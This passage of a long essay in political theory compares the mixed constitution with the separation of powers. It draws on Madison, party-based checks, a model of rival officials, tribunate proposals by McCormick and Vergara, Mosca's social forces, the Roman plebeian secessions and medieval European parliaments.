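The fifth step gives officeholders a motive to defend their branch, as class interest did in the British theory. A lord defended the House of Lords because he was a lord before he entered it and would remain one after he left. Madison's senator may have been a lawyer the year before, and he defends the Senate because his importance now depends on it.

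Madison thought the legislature would be the strongest branch in a republic, so he wanted to split it into two chambers with different methods of election and to strengthen the executive. He counted the division between state and federal governments as a second layer of protection.

Calabresi, Berghausen and Albertson (2012), in *The Rise and Fall of the Separation of Powers*, argue that the Enlightenment ended the mixed regime for good by making hereditary office unacceptable, and that the separation of functions replaced it. Their account is too simple, because Adams wanted a balance of orders without inheritance. They also observe that Congress went on to claim powers that had belonged to the Lords and Commons, and the president powers that had belonged to the King, so in that respect Madison's offices resembled the estates they replaced.

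### Many interests instead of two

Rival offices protect the people from their rulers, but Madison also worried about one part of the people oppressing another. The second half of *Federalist* 51 considers two remedies. The first is an authority independent of the majority, such as a hereditary king. Madison rejects this because the king might side with an unjust majority, or turn against everyone. The second is a society with so many interests that an unjust majority is unlikely to form.

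Madison had explained the second remedy in *Federalist* 10 (1787). A faction is a group that unites around some passion or interest against the rights of others or the good of the community. Its most common and lasting cause is the unequal distribution of property, which sets creditors against debtors and gives landowners, manufacturers, merchants and bankers different interests. A government could remove the causes of faction only by destroying liberty or by giving everyone the same opinions, so it has to control the effects. If the faction is a minority, the rest can outvote it. If it is a majority, the best protection is the size of the country. A large republic contains more interests, so a majority is less likely to share one, and if it does, its members will find it harder to discover one another and act together.

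Madison accepted that economic classes exist but denied that they would settle into two or three permanent blocs, each needing its own chamber.

Madison's argument has two weaknesses. People who find it hard to unite against a minority will also find it hard to unite against their government. Madison knew he was borrowing from tyrants. He wrote to Thomas Jefferson in October 1787 that "divide and rule", with some qualifications, was the only policy by which a republic could be justly governed. The argument also fails if one division outweighs all the others. At the Convention on 30 June 1787, Madison said that the main conflict of interest in the country was between states with many slaves and states with few. He had considered allotting seats in one chamber by free population alone and in the other by total population, counting slaves in full, to give the North the advantage in the first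 and the South in the second. This would have been a mixed constitution for two regions, in which enslaved people increased the power of their owners. He mentioned the idea but did not press it, partly because he did not want to encourage the division.

### One electorate and two majorities

Dionne argues that the Convention's real innovation was a common electorate. Anyone who could vote for the lower house of his state legislature could also vote for the House of Representatives. The Constitution gave no other class of voter a special place, and the delegates left out property qualifications for federal office, although they had voted eight states to three for them on 26 July.

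Pinckney's "one order" was much smaller than the population. States could still exclude people from voting by sex, race, wealth or religion, and under the federal rule their decisions also determined who could vote in federal elections. Dionne defends the rule as more democratic than any earlier union of the colonies or states, and points out that the federal electorate would grow whenever a state extended the vote. Both claims are fair, but an excluded group could enter the federal electorate only through the states that had excluded it.

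Dionne's account of the Senate raises a problem for Madison. The delegates wanted an upper house that could resist a popular majority in the lower one. The British nobles, despite their land and titles, had failed to stop the rise of the Commons, and a few rich Americans would do no better against a popular majority. An early plan would have let the lower house elect the upper, which could then hardly have defied it. The Convention instead let state legislatures choose two senators for each state, on the principle, as Dionne sums it up, that only popular power can check popular power. A majority of the state legislatures had its own voters behind it, so it could resist a national majority.

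In this account, the Senate gets its strength from both its members' ambition and a different set of supporters. It looks more like a class-specific institution, with states in place of classes, than a pure case of Madison's fifth step. Madison disliked this arrangement because he had wanted larger states to have more senators, and he regarded the equal votes as a concession the small states had forced on the rest.

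### Do offices create rivals?

A president who gains power for the presidency holds all of it himself, while a member of the House who defends its powers gets only a small share of what it keeps and may upset a president who could have helped him get re-elected. Hume had noticed much the same thing about the Commons, whose members often wanted a post from the Crown more than they wanted a strong House. The Constitution addresses part of this problem by forbidding members of Congress to hold executive office at the same time, though they can still resign to accept one.

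Political parties are a bigger difficulty. Madison did not plan for national parties in 1788, although he helped to found one within a few years. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that parties changed how the whole system works. Elected officials want to win the next election and enact certain policies. Voters rarely reward them for protecting the powers of their branch, but often reward or punish them for what their party does. Congress therefore has a strong motive to check the president when the other party controls at least one chamber. When one party controls the presidency and both chambers, most of that motive disappears, even though the offices and their legal powers are unchanged.

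Impeachments fit this well. The House impeached presidents four times between 1868 and 2021, each time when the president's opponents controlled it. The evidence on investigations is less consistent. The political scientist David Mayhew found in *Divided We Govern* (1991) that since 1946 Congress had held major investigations of the executive about as often under one-party control as under divided control. Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz used a broader measure in *Divided Government and Congressional Investigations* (2008) and found more and longer investigations when the parties shared control. They also found that the effect depended on how united the parties were, which may help explain the different results, since the parties of Mayhew's period were unusually disunited.

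Offices do sometimes create the loyalty Madison expected. In 1937 Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress to let him add up to six justices to the Supreme Court, which had been striking down his laws. His party held about three-quarters of the Senate, but the Senate voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee, where it died. In 1952 the Court ruled six to three that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, although he and Roosevelt had appointed all nine justices. Life tenure probably helped, as Madison said it would. But Robert Jackson, who voted with the majority, warned in his opinion that party loyalties, "sometimes more binding than law", extend a president's control into the other branches.

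So an office can give its holder an interest of his own, but other interests often outweigh it. Levinson and Pildes's argument is convincing for Congress when parties are disciplined, but weaker for judges, who never face another election.

### Two officials and one treasury

In *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (1997), the economists Torsten Persson, Gérard Roland and Guido Tabellini had already worked out the conditions under which rival offices protect voters. In their model, politicians can divert public money to themselves, and voters can respond only by voting them out at the next election. A simplified version with invented numbers shows the main idea.

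Suppose a government could raise at most 100 a year in taxes, the services that voters want cost 30, and politicians value next year's income at nine-tenths of this year's. A single ruler can steal the whole 100 once and lose office, or take a smaller amount every year and stay. A yearly amount *r* is worth 10*r* to him in total (*r* + 0.9*r* + 0.81*r* and so on). Voters therefore have to let him keep 10 a year, or he will steal everything now.

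Next, suppose two officials can each take money without the other's consent. Each compares ten times his yearly share with what he could take all at once, which is 100 minus the other's share. Both refrain from doing so only if each gets about 9 a year, so the voters lose about 18. Dividing power has made the voters worse off because two people now take from the same treasury.

Finally, suppose one official sets the taxes and the other divides up the money. The first has no reason to raise more than necessary, because the second would take any extra. If the first official cares even slightly about keeping his job, he will raise about 33, which covers the services and the second official's share. The second official can then steal at most 33, so a share of a little over 3 a year is enough to keep him honest.

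| | Lost to politicians each year |
|---|---|
| One ruler | 10 |
| Two officials who can each take money alone | about 18 |
| One sets the taxes, the other divides the money | about 3 |

Persson, Roland and Tabellini draw the same lesson from the full model. Separation helps voters when the officials' interests conflict and neither can make policy without the other's agreement. If either condition fails, separation may do nothing or even cause harm.

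The two officials in the last case could do much better by making a deal in which the first raises 100 and the second gives him half before the voters remove them both. The deal fails only because the second official, once he has the money, has no reason to pay. A party can give him a reason, because it controls nominations and future jobs and can punish a member who cheats a colleague. The two officials can then act like a single ruler, and the voters are back to losing 10 a year. The nobles who filled all of Venice's offices could have made such deals too, because they had to go on living with one another.

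Levinson and Pildes suggest giving the opposition party some oversight powers, so that someone would still be willing to check the government when one party controls every branch. Germany's constitution already requires the Bundestag, its main legislative chamber, to set up a committee of inquiry when a quarter of its members ask for one. But after the 2013 election, the two opposition parties together held only a fifth of the seats, so they could use this right only because the governing parties agreed to lower the threshold for that parliament.

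## Which ideal reaches concentrated power: four test cases

Germany's committees of inquiry are useful only when the opposition wants to expose something that the government would rather hide. If both sides come from the same class, or depend on the same donor, nobody may ask for one. Four simple cases bring out which kinds of concentrated power each ideal can prevent:

- Case A: A country has a separate legislature, executive and judiciary, and nobody serves in two of them, but the members of all three come from one class.
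- Case B: In a society without great differences of wealth or rank, one elected person makes the laws, carries them out and judges people under them.
- Case C: Nobles and commons can each veto any new law, but the king's ministers can punish whomever they like.
- Case D: A private person with no office controls something that every branch of government needs.

| | Does it break the separation of functions? | Does it break the mixed constitution? |
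|---|---|---|
| A: one class in every branch | No | Yes, because other groups cannot refuse anything |
| B: one elected ruler | Yes | Hard to say, because there are no groups to balance |
| C: unchecked ministers | Yes | Not if the groups can veto only laws |
| D: private owner | No | No |

### Case A: one class in every branch

Montesquieu complained that Venice gave legislative, executive and judicial power to separate bodies but filled them all from the nobility. For a modern version, suppose that landlords hold every seat in the legislature, every ministry and every judgeship. The legislature passes a law allowing a landlord to evict anyone whose rent is a week late. A minister sends bailiffs to enforce it, and a judge who has never met the minister finds that the tenant was eight days late. Each branch has kept to its own function, and this gives the tenants some protection, because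 they know the rule in advance and a landlord cannot evict them on a whim. But nobody with the power to stop the law had any reason to. In a mixed constitution, the tenants would have had their own assembly or official with the power to block it.

In *The Puzzling Absence of Economic Power in Constitutional Theory*, the legal scholar Sitaraman (2016) argues that American constitutional lawyers have largely overlooked this problem, although it was the main concern of writers on mixed government for two thousand years. He collects evidence that the United States has a similar problem. Working-class people have made up more than half the labour force for at least a century but never more than 2 percent of Congress. The median member of Congress was worth over $1 million in 2014, compared with about $56,000 for the median household in 2013. These backgrounds probably matter, since the political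 scientist Nicholas Carnes found that legislators from different occupations vote differently on economic questions.

Sitaraman also relies on a study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who compared survey answers from 1981 to 2002 with what the government later did. Once they accounted for the preferences of richer people and organised interests, they found that average citizens had almost no independent influence. The majority often got what it wanted, but only because the rich wanted it too, which Gilens and Page call "democracy by coincidence".

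The finding is less stark than it sounds. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien 2017) re-examined the same 1,779 policy questions and found that the middle class and the rich disagreed on only 185 of them. The rich got their way on 53 percent of those. So a government of well-off people does not always defeat everyone else. But the data don't cover proposals that never reached a survey because nobody in office would have considered them.

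Madison trusted the majority to outvote a selfish minority, but Sitaraman thinks this fails if both parties' candidates depend on the same rich minority. Levinson and Pildes hope that rival parties will check each other. He similarly objects that two parties that agree about bank regulation will not check each other on it, even if they fight bitterly about other things.

By 2016 Levinson was himself arguing more generally that constitutional lawyers worry about how much power Congress or the president has and pay too little attention to which groups in society control them. Suppose a farm lobby has equal influence over Congress and the agriculture department. Moving decisions about subsidies from one to the other changes the balance between the branches but leaves the lobby as powerful as before. In her reply, *Confronting Power in Public Law* (2016), the legal scholar Kate Andrias agrees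 that constitutional lawyers neglect this question, but thinks Levinson discusses it too abstractly and is too reluctant to judge whether the present distribution of power is acceptable.

### Case B: one ruler in an equal society

Suppose a country of small farmers elects a president every four years and gives her all three functions of government. She decrees that newspapers need a licence, closes one that has criticised her, and sentences its editor to five years in prison. Under a separation of functions, she could have taken at most one of these steps.

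The mixed constitution helps less, because the country has no nobles and commons to set against each other. A follower of Polybius could say that the country has a monarch but lacks the other two elements, and recommend adding a council and an assembly. That would be an improvement, but both bodies would consist of the same kind of farmers, so their members would have no class interest in resisting the president or one another. They would need another motive, such as the pride of office that Madison relied on.

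Elections are not protection enough, because the president can imprison her rivals before the next vote, and a majority that likes her may not mind what happens to the editor. The farmers' property does not reliably protect them either. Harrington would have expected them to overthrow a ruler who owned so little, but they would have to act together, and she could arrest the first few who tried.

Aristotle called this kind of rule an elective tyranny. His example is Pittacus, whom the people of Mytilene chose to lead them against a group of exiles. Pittacus reportedly gave up power after ten years, but only because he decided to.

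### Case C: vetoes over laws but not over ministers

England in the 1630s was close to this case. No statute could pass without the Lords and the Commons. But the king's councillors sat as judges in the Court of Star Chamber, alongside senior judges from the ordinary courts and without a jury. In 1637 the court sentenced three Puritan critics of the bishops, William Prynne, Henry Burton and John Bastwick, to have their ears cut off and to be imprisoned for life. Charles I was governing without Parliament at the time, but a veto over new laws would not have helped the three men, because the councillors did not need a new law to punish them. Parliament abolished the court in 1641.

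A separation of functions rules out such a court, since ministers may not judge. A mixed constitution can also rule it out if the groups' vetoes cover more than laws. Sitaraman notes that a Roman tribune could stop any official action at any stage, including a prosecution. So if a consul wanted to punish a plebeian, the plebeian could appeal to an officer of his own class.

This protection works only if the tribune is willing to use it. If nobles and plebs both hate a man, perhaps because of his religion, no group may be willing to defend him. An independent judge may share the prejudice, but must at least hear the case and say which law the man has broken.

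### Case D: the private owner

In February 1895 the US Treasury was about to run out of the gold it had promised in exchange for its notes, and the House of Representatives had just rejected President Grover Cleveland's plan to borrow more. The banker J. P. Morgan, who held no public office, led a syndicate that sold the Treasury 3.5 million ounces of gold in exchange for bonds. The syndicate took the bonds at a price of 104.5 and offered them to the public at 112.25. Morgan probably did the country a service, but he could drive a hard bargain because the government had almost no alternative.

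One person could own something that the legislature, the ministries and the courts all need every day, such as the country's only payment network or the AI systems that do most of the government's routine work. Officials in each branch can guess what would upset him, so he does not have to give any orders. He can influence every branch without performing any of the functions of government, which remain fully separate.

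A mixed constitution does not stop him either and may even protect him. His position rests on existing property law, so weakening his position takes a new law. If king, nobles and commons must all agree to break up his company, he needs to win over only one of them to stop them. The same is true of two elected chambers and a president with a veto. As Sitaraman points out, rich people and businesses often want only to keep things as they are, which is much easier than passing a new law. The owner could still lose if other rich people resented his prices, but neither ideal guarantees that they will.

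A well-organised group of rich people can have a similar hold over government. Andrias (2015), in *Separations of Wealth*, argues that organised wealth helps explain both the growth of presidential power and the gridlock in Congress, which most commentators blame on the parties. Sitaraman gives the example of the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks' trading on their own account. Before regulators published a proposal, 93 percent of their meetings with outsiders were with financial firms, their law firms and industry groups, and 4 percent were with public interest groups. Meetings do not prove influence, and regulators have good reason to ask banks how banking works. But needing information that the banks controlled also made the regulators dependent on them.

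Andrias wants the law to help ordinary people form organisations strong enough to push back. Others would balance wealth directly, as Harrington wanted to balance land. In *Republican Constitutionalism*, the political theorist Vergara (2022) wants constitutions to limit private wealth through a tax and a cap on property. She builds on a proposal by David Casassas and Jurgen De Wispelaere for a basic income, a ceiling on wealth and democratic control over the economy. Vergara thinks a basic income alone would not be enough, because people would spend it with the same owners and keep depending on them.

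A cap on wealth would not cover every private owner in case D, because someone well under it could still control the only port or a vital patent. The owner's power depends on whether the government can get what the owner controls from somebody else, so a second supplier might help more than a tax. The state could also take over the property. Whoever ran it would then be an official whose powers the constitution could divide and limit, but the government as a whole would be stronger.

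In a related essay, *Economic Structure and Constitutional Structure*, Sitaraman distinguishes "class warfare constitutions", which gave rich and poor separate places in government, from "middle-class constitutions", which did not. He places the U.S. Constitution in the second group. Madison and Jefferson expected a country of independent farmers, with plenty of land for more of them, and a constitution without class checks is much safer there.

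Sitaraman doubts that any single barrier against wealth would hold. He cites the legal scholars Samuel Issacharoff and Pamela Karlan, who say that political money, like water, will always go somewhere. Even if a chamber were open only to workers, rich people could court its members with advertising, lobbyists and educational trips. He still sees value in barriers, because several imperfect ones together can make influence expensive. Laws against bribery, for example, do nothing about campaign donations, but hardly anyone would repeal them.

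### Are modern democracies already mixed?

Some scholars think the separation of functions is no longer worth defending as a theory. In *The mixed constitution versus the separation of powers* (2010), Mogens Herman Hansen, a historian of Athenian democracy, argues that it now has so many exceptions that it makes modern democracy harder to understand. *The mixed constitution* (2010), the British Academy's summary of a lecture he gave that year, calls Montesquieu's version "obsolete". According to *Where’s the Democracy?*, Keith Sutherland's report of the lecture on openDemocracy, Hansen's examples included courts that overturn statutes and leaders who take their countries to war on their own initiative.

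Hansen would instead call these governments mixed constitutions. In Delruelle's account of the scheme, the president or prime minister is the monarchical part. Members of parliament, judges, ministers' staff and senior officials are the aristocratic part, and citizens' use of their civil and political rights is the democratic part.

The French political theorist Bernard Manin came to a similar view by studying elections. Until the late eighteenth century, political writers generally shared the Greek view that elections favour the few and lotteries the many. Sitaraman summarises Manin's reasons for agreeing about elections. Voters may treat candidates as unequally as they please, and they have to choose someone who stands out. Candidates who are already well known have an advantage, and becoming well known costs money. But everyone can vote, so elections are democratic as well as aristocratic.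 According to te Velde's *Democracy and the Strange Death of Mixed Government in the Nineteenth Century* (2018), Manin ends his book by calling representative government "the mixed constitution of modern times".

Hansen is right that no modern government fully separates the three functions, but few people ever wanted one to. Separating them can still be worthwhile despite many exceptions. Case C remains a good reason to stop a minister from sentencing his critics, whatever other functions ministers now perform.

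Calling modern democracies mixed also makes their democratic part sound stronger than it is. Sutherland asks how much that part amounts to if voters can only choose between two sets of aristocrats whose plans they can hardly tell apart. Vergara goes further in *Crisis of the Representative Republic*, the introduction to her book *Systemic Corruption* (2020). She calls today's democracies "monocratic regimes with separation of functions", because the few hold all the ruling offices and the many have no institution of their own. She doesn't count elections, recalls and referendums as such an institution, since people use them as individuals and not as a body.

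That last step seems too strict. In Switzerland, 50,000 citizens can force a national vote on a new federal law by signing a petition within 100 days, and voters have stopped many laws this way. Where voters have no such power, Vergara's argument is stronger. They can remove a government at the next election, but they cannot block a law when it passes, as a group in a mixed constitution can. Universal suffrage is therefore compatible with case A.

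### McCormick's tribunate

The political theorist John McCormick wants to give ordinary Americans an office modelled on the Roman tribunes. In an article, *Contain the Wealthy and Patrol the Magistrates* (2006), he drew attention to three practices that modern republics have dropped: offices closed to the rich, selection by a combination of lottery and election, and political trials. In his book *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011) he proposes a constitutional amendment to create a People's Tribunate. Sitaraman and the legal scholar Vermeule, in *Power to the People*, a review of the book, describe how it would work:

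- A lottery picks 51 citizens to serve for one year, which they cannot repeat. The richest 10 percent of households are not eligible, and neither are established politicians. Members receive a salary, get their old jobs back afterwards, and have benefits such as free college for their children.
- By majority vote, they can veto one act of Congress, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision during the year.
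- They can call one national referendum, with tight limits on campaign spending. If the voters approve the proposal, it becomes federal law.
- With three-quarters of the votes, they can begin impeachment proceedings against one official from each branch.
- A later tribunate can indict members of an earlier one for misconduct. Nobody may reduce the tribunate's powers, although they can grow.

This is a direct but weak response to case A. A body that can stop one law a year does not hold a share of government large enough to block the others. Vermeule points out that Congress could pass two bad laws, knowing that one would survive. The tribunes could ask voters to repeal the other in their referendum, so Congress might have to pass three. McCormick could allow more vetoes, but each addition would make it easier for the tribunes to bring government to a halt.

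Vermeule also expects the rich to influence the tribunes through the experts who brief them. McCormick would choose experts who are as non-partisan as possible, but Vermeule replies that experts from both parties may share the outlook of the well-off. That seems right, though it is also true of the experts who advise Congress. Vermeule adds that federal agencies already consult ordinary citizens through bodies such as the Advisory Commission on Childhood Vaccines. But these bodies can only advise, and McCormick wants ordinary citizens to be able to veto government decisions.

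A lottery also makes the result depend on luck. If 40 percent of eligible citizens held a view, there would be about a 7 percent chance that most of the 51 citizens drawn would hold it. Very few people would ever serve, since an adult's chance of selection in any year would be roughly one in five million.

### Vergara's plebeian branch

Vergara's plan involves far more people. She takes it largely from the Marquis de Condorcet, who thought the American separation of powers only hid a second system of government, based on "intrigue, corruption and indifference". His draft constitution for France in 1793 divided citizens into local assemblies of 450 to 900 people. Anyone who collected fifty signatures could ask his assembly to review a law or propose a new one. If enough other assemblies agreed, the national legislature had to act, and if it refused or ignored their wishes, the voters replaced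 it.

Vergara would add a similar "plebeian branch" to existing democracies. Its local councils could initiate, veto or repeal laws and policies, overturn judicial decisions and appointments, recall representatives, and begin the writing of a new constitution. A separate tribunate, chosen by lottery at each level of government, would make sure officials carried out the councils' decisions. Unlike McCormick's tribunes, its members would have no policy of their own.

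Vergara's tribunate would also investigate corruption, begin impeachments and recommend penalties. If the branch concerned disagreed with a recommendation, all the tribunes together would give the final judgment in a mass trial. She wants this because she does not trust elites to judge one another. McCormick's tribunes would have to send their cases to the Senate, which acquitted Donald Trump in both of his impeachment trials.

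But her solution to case A recreates the problem in case C, because the office that accuses an official would also decide whether he is guilty, as the king's councillors did in Star Chamber. A large jury chosen by a separate lottery would be safer, since neither the elite nor the prosecutors would decide the verdict. The danger is greater if the penalty is severe. Vergara reports that in 2018 McCormick suggested popular trials that could sentence rich citizens and officials to death for corruption, while exempting the poor from execution.

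### Should the law recognise a class?

Sitaraman calls a literal revival of mixed government "wildly unrealistic", but he considers some versions as a thought experiment. One would limit the wealth of candidates for the House of Representatives, and another would have each state reserve one of its two Senate seats for someone below a certain level of wealth. He sees no need to reserve anything for the rich, because they already do well enough in elections.

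One of his worries is that such rules would entrench the classes they recognise. People whom the law treats as poor may come to think of themselves that way and stop trying to change their position. Countries that share power between religious or ethnic groups offer a precedent. Since 1943 Lebanon has by custom had a Maronite Christian president, a Sunni prime minister and a Shia speaker of parliament. The 1989 agreement to end its civil war promised to phase out political sectarianism, but the three posts still go to the same communities.

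McCormick's tribunate is less likely to have this effect. It would put 90 percent of households in the same category, and a family can leave the top tenth much more easily than it can change its religion. McCormick also argues that ignoring class lets the rich dominate unnoticed. Reserved seats for workers in the House would be riskier, because the politicians who held them would have a reason to preserve the category.

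Excluding the rich also seems to conflict with equal citizenship. *Why don’t philosophers propose institutional reforms?*, a short paper on McCormick's plan, objects that the plan violates liberal principles of individual freedom and leaves the tribunes accountable to nobody. It proposes instead a tribunate open to everyone. These tribunes could not veto a law, but they could force a national vote on repealing it, and if they lost three such votes they would all lose office. *The Tribunate as a Realist Democratic Innovation* likewise proposes a tribunate drawn by lot from all inhabitants.

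Rich people would still be able to vote and to hold every other office, as a defender of the exclusion can point out. But the exclusion achieves little, because an open lottery for 51 places would pick about five people from the richest tenth, who could not outvote the other 46. The best reason to keep them out is the one Adams gave for a separate senate, that a few rich and confident members may lead the rest. That could happen, but a good chairman might prevent it just as well, so it is a weak reason for the law to treat citizens unequally.

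Any exclusion also needs a definition of the elite, and researchers do not agree on one. Gilens and Page looked at the richest tenth by income, other studies at the richest 1 percent by wealth, and Carnes at people's occupations. In 2022 an American household needed about $1.9 million to be in the top tenth by wealth. That cutoff would exclude a retired couple with a house in San Francisco and admit a young corporate lawyer who earns $400,000 a year but still has student debt. A few such mistakes would hardly affect a lottery, but they would matter much more if the rule decided who could stand for Congress. Candidates would then have a strong incentive to hide their wealth, as Hume said rich Romans did with their land. A definition based on office would be easier to apply, but it would count the private owner in case D as one of the people.

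The oldest objection is deadlock. Te Velde quotes the French lawyer Jean Chas, who warned in 1817 that mixed government meant "perpetual combat" and might end in civil war. Te Velde thinks the idea lost its appeal during the nineteenth century because people came to want vigorous government more than stable government. Deadlock should worry McCormick and Vergara in particular, since the rich often benefit when nothing changes. Their best reply is that their institutions could also propose laws. McCormick's single referendum could do more against entrenched wealth than his three vetoes, and Vergara's councils could start as many proposals as they liked, although they might struggle to agree on any.

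Vermeule and Sitaraman both see a more basic problem: a government controlled by the rich is unlikely to create an institution to restrain them. Sitaraman answers that the rich rarely control every official, and that wars and economic crises can weaken them. He adds that they may also give way because they fear something worse, as when the United States adopted its corporate tax in the early twentieth century partly because the tax's supporters hoped to head off a personal income tax.

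## What gives a social group the means to check a ruler

In *Elementi di scienza politica* (1923), known in English as *The Ruling Class*, the Italian political theorist Gaetano Mosca argued that one organ of government can limit another only if a different social force supports it. His social forces include military skill, land, money, religious authority and learning, each of which gives some people influence over others. Mosca thought nobody would obey an institution that had only its legal powers to rely on. Even if a government controlled by the rich agreed to create a people's tribunate, for example, the tribunes might be ignored.

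Mosca thought that a small class rules every society, including democracies, so he did not expect the majority to restrain its rulers directly. He hoped instead that members of the ruling class would draw on different sources of power, so that a bishop, a landowner or a general could refuse the others something without losing his position. If one source of power absorbed the rest, for example because the state owned all the land and employed everyone with an education, Mosca expected despotism under any constitution. He complained that Montesquieu's followers had paid too much attention to the legal form of the separation of powers and too little to its social basis.

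Mosca's claim is hard to test because one can nearly always find some social force behind a check that worked. The Supreme Court had no troops or money of its own when it ended Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952. A defender of Mosca could point to the steel companies, which opposed the seizure, but the steelworkers' union supported Truman. The claim becomes more useful if one can say in advance what a group needs to refuse a ruler.

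### Five conditions

Suppose a king wants to double the tax on wool, and the wool merchants want to stop him. They will need:

- Resources of their own. If they live on royal pensions, or trade under licences that he can cancel, he can ruin anyone who refuses.
- An interest distinct from his. If he plans to spend the money on a war that will open new markets for wool, they may be glad to pay.
- The ability to act together. If each merchant has to decide alone, the king can offer the first few a discount and prosecute the rest. Mosca observed that a hundred people acting in concert will defeat a thousand whom they can deal with one by one.
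- A recognised share in decisions. Without one, the merchants hear about the tax after it has become law and can resist it only by smuggling or revolt.
- Something the king needs and cannot easily replace. If he can borrow from foreign bankers instead, he can let the merchants refuse.

Harrington focused on resources and thought that power followed the ownership of land. But wealth does not protect people whom the ruler can do without. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, give an example from the historian John Veitch. Medieval kings usually repaid their lenders because they wanted to borrow again. But in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants were lending on a larger scale, Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews, who had long supplied the Crown with money.

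How long a ruler can wait also affects whether he can replace a group with another class, foreign mercenaries or, eventually, a machine. A king who could train a new army in two years still needs the old one if an enemy is a week away.

### The secessions of the Roman plebs

Machiavelli mentioned that the Roman plebs sometimes walked out of the city. The historian Livy describes the first of these secessions, which he dates to 494 BCE. Many plebeians were in debt, and a creditor could seize a man who failed to pay. After one campaign, the senators feared trouble if the soldiers went home, so they ordered the army out again on the pretext of another war. Some soldiers suggested killing the consuls to escape their oath to obey them, until others said that a crime would not release them from it. The soldiers marched instead to the Sacred Mount, about three miles from Rome, where they built a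 camp and stayed for several days without attacking anyone.

The senators feared that an enemy would arrive while the army was away, so they negotiated. The plebs won the right to elect tribunes, who could protect them against the consuls. Patricians, the hereditary nobility, could not hold the office, and nobody could lawfully harm a tribune.

In this story the plebs had everything on the list except a recognised share in decisions. They owned their weapons, wanted relief from creditors whom the senators tended to protect, were already organised into army units, and were Rome's only soldiers. They used this leverage to get an office, and afterwards they could often stop a consul without leaving the city.

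The plebeians left Rome again in 449 BCE, when a board of ten men who had suspended the tribunate refused to give up power, and they got their tribunes back. After another secession, in about 287 BCE, a new law made the decisions of the plebeian assembly binding on all citizens, including patricians.

The sources for the first two secessions are poor. Livy wrote more than 450 years after the first one, and no Roman wrote a history of the city until about 200 BCE. Livy admits that most of the early records perished when the Gauls sacked Rome, around 390 BCE. Ancient writers disagreed about whether the plebs went to the Sacred Mount or the Aventine Hill, and whether they first elected two tribunes or five. Dionysius of Halicarnassus, a Greek contemporary of Livy, says that the settlement included relief for debtors, which Livy does not mention. The discussion about killing the consuls was probably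 invented. The secession of 287 happened closer to the time of the first Roman historians, but Livy's account of it is lost and only short notices survive.

The tribunate certainly existed, and one of its odd features is consistent with an origin in a strike. The tribunes' safety originally rested on an oath by the plebs to kill anyone who harmed them, which would hardly have been needed if the state already protected them. The plebs probably won the office by acting together against the state, and refusing to fight was the strongest pressure they could apply, but the dates and details are uncertain.

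By the first century BCE this kind of refusal would have achieved much less, because citizens who walked out of Rome would not have taken the army with them. Generals recruited poor volunteers, who served abroad for years and relied on their commander to get them land when they retired.

### Why kings called parliaments, and why they stopped

Roman history gives only a few cases, all in one city. Medieval and early modern Europe had dozens of rulers who needed their subjects' money and asked for it in parliaments. The economic historians van Zanden, Buringh and Bosker (2012) compare 32 of these parliaments in *The rise and decline of European parliaments, 1188–1789*. They count an assembly as a parliament only if it included town representatives as well as nobles or clergy.

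By this definition the first parliament met in the Spanish kingdom of León in 1188. The new king, Alfonso IX, promised not to make war, peace or treaties without the advice of the bishops, nobles and "good men". The towns also paid him not to reduce the value of the coinage for seven years, after which he had to negotiate again.

Van Zanden and colleagues measure a parliament's activity by the number of years in each century in which it met. The average rose from 0.3 in the twelfth century to 36 in the sixteenth, then fell to 24 in the eighteenth. After 1500, parliaments in England, the Netherlands and Sweden met more often, while those in Spain, Portugal, France and most of central Europe met less and less.

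English records show how far meetings of Parliament depended on the king's needs. Between 1307 and 1508, kings always called Parliament in the first year of their reign, when their hold on the throne was weakest. The chance that it would not meet in a given year was 14 percent in years four to seven of a reign and about 50 percent in years fifteen to twenty-two.

War also forced kings to call parliaments, because towns could raise money quickly. From about 1500, many kings found other ways to pay for their wars. In 1439 the French king had introduced a tax that his own officials managed without any parliament's approval. The Spanish Crown had silver from America, and the Danish king had the tolls on ships entering the Baltic. Permanent armies then let kings put down parliaments that objected. The estates of Bohemia rebelled in 1618 and those of Catalonia in 1640, and both lost.

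Denmark's last parliament of this kind, in 1660, also seems to fit James Mill's objection that two parties will combine against the third. The clergy and the townsmen supported the king against the nobles, and he then ruled without any of them.

Montesquieu noticed that an even balance between king and people was difficult to keep, and that the king usually had the advantage because he led the army. Van Zanden and colleagues add a financial reason, which they take from the economic historian Jean-Laurent Rosenthal. If a king and a parliament share the gains from a war, each has less reason to pay for it than a single ruler would. Parliament also fears that the king will later use the army at home. A country with divided power may therefore raise less money than its rivals and lose, which pushes it towards either royal or parliamentary control. This makes a mixed constitution harder to maintain,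 mainly in countries that often fight wars.

### Did active parliaments help cities grow?

Van Zanden and colleagues also test whether cities grew larger under active parliaments. They relate the populations of European cities with at least 10,000 inhabitants, at hundred-year intervals from 800 to 1800, to how often the region's parliament had met in the previous century. They compare each city with itself at other dates, so a permanent advantage such as a good harbour cannot produce the result. They also adjust for growth shared by cities across Europe and for changes such as becoming a capital or gaining a university.

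Merely having a parliament made no clear difference to city population, but each additional year in a century that the parliament met was associated with a city population about 0.2 percent larger. On that estimate, cities under a parliament that met every year would be about a fifth larger than those under one that never met. The effect is statistically significant at the 5 percent level only for parliaments that met in at least 35 years of the century. Without Britain and the Low Countries, it is significant only at the 10 percent level.

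This does not prove that parliaments made cities grow, because expanding trade could have both enlarged the cities and given their merchants enough money to demand more meetings. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need something that changed how often parliaments met but had no other effect on cities. They say this is very hard to find, and they call their results a first step.

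City growth is also a rather indirect measure of who could stop a king, and the number of parliamentary meetings sometimes is too. Henry VIII called Parliament year after year between 1529 and 1536 because he needed its help in breaking with the Pope, but it gave him most of what he asked for. The history of when kings called parliaments is better evidence of leverage than city growth is.

### English debt after 1688

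Lenders can quickly see whether anyone can restrain a king. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. When the year ended, he paid the interest but made the lenders renew the loan, and they did not get their money back until 1628. The courts were unlikely to help them, because the king could dismiss judges.

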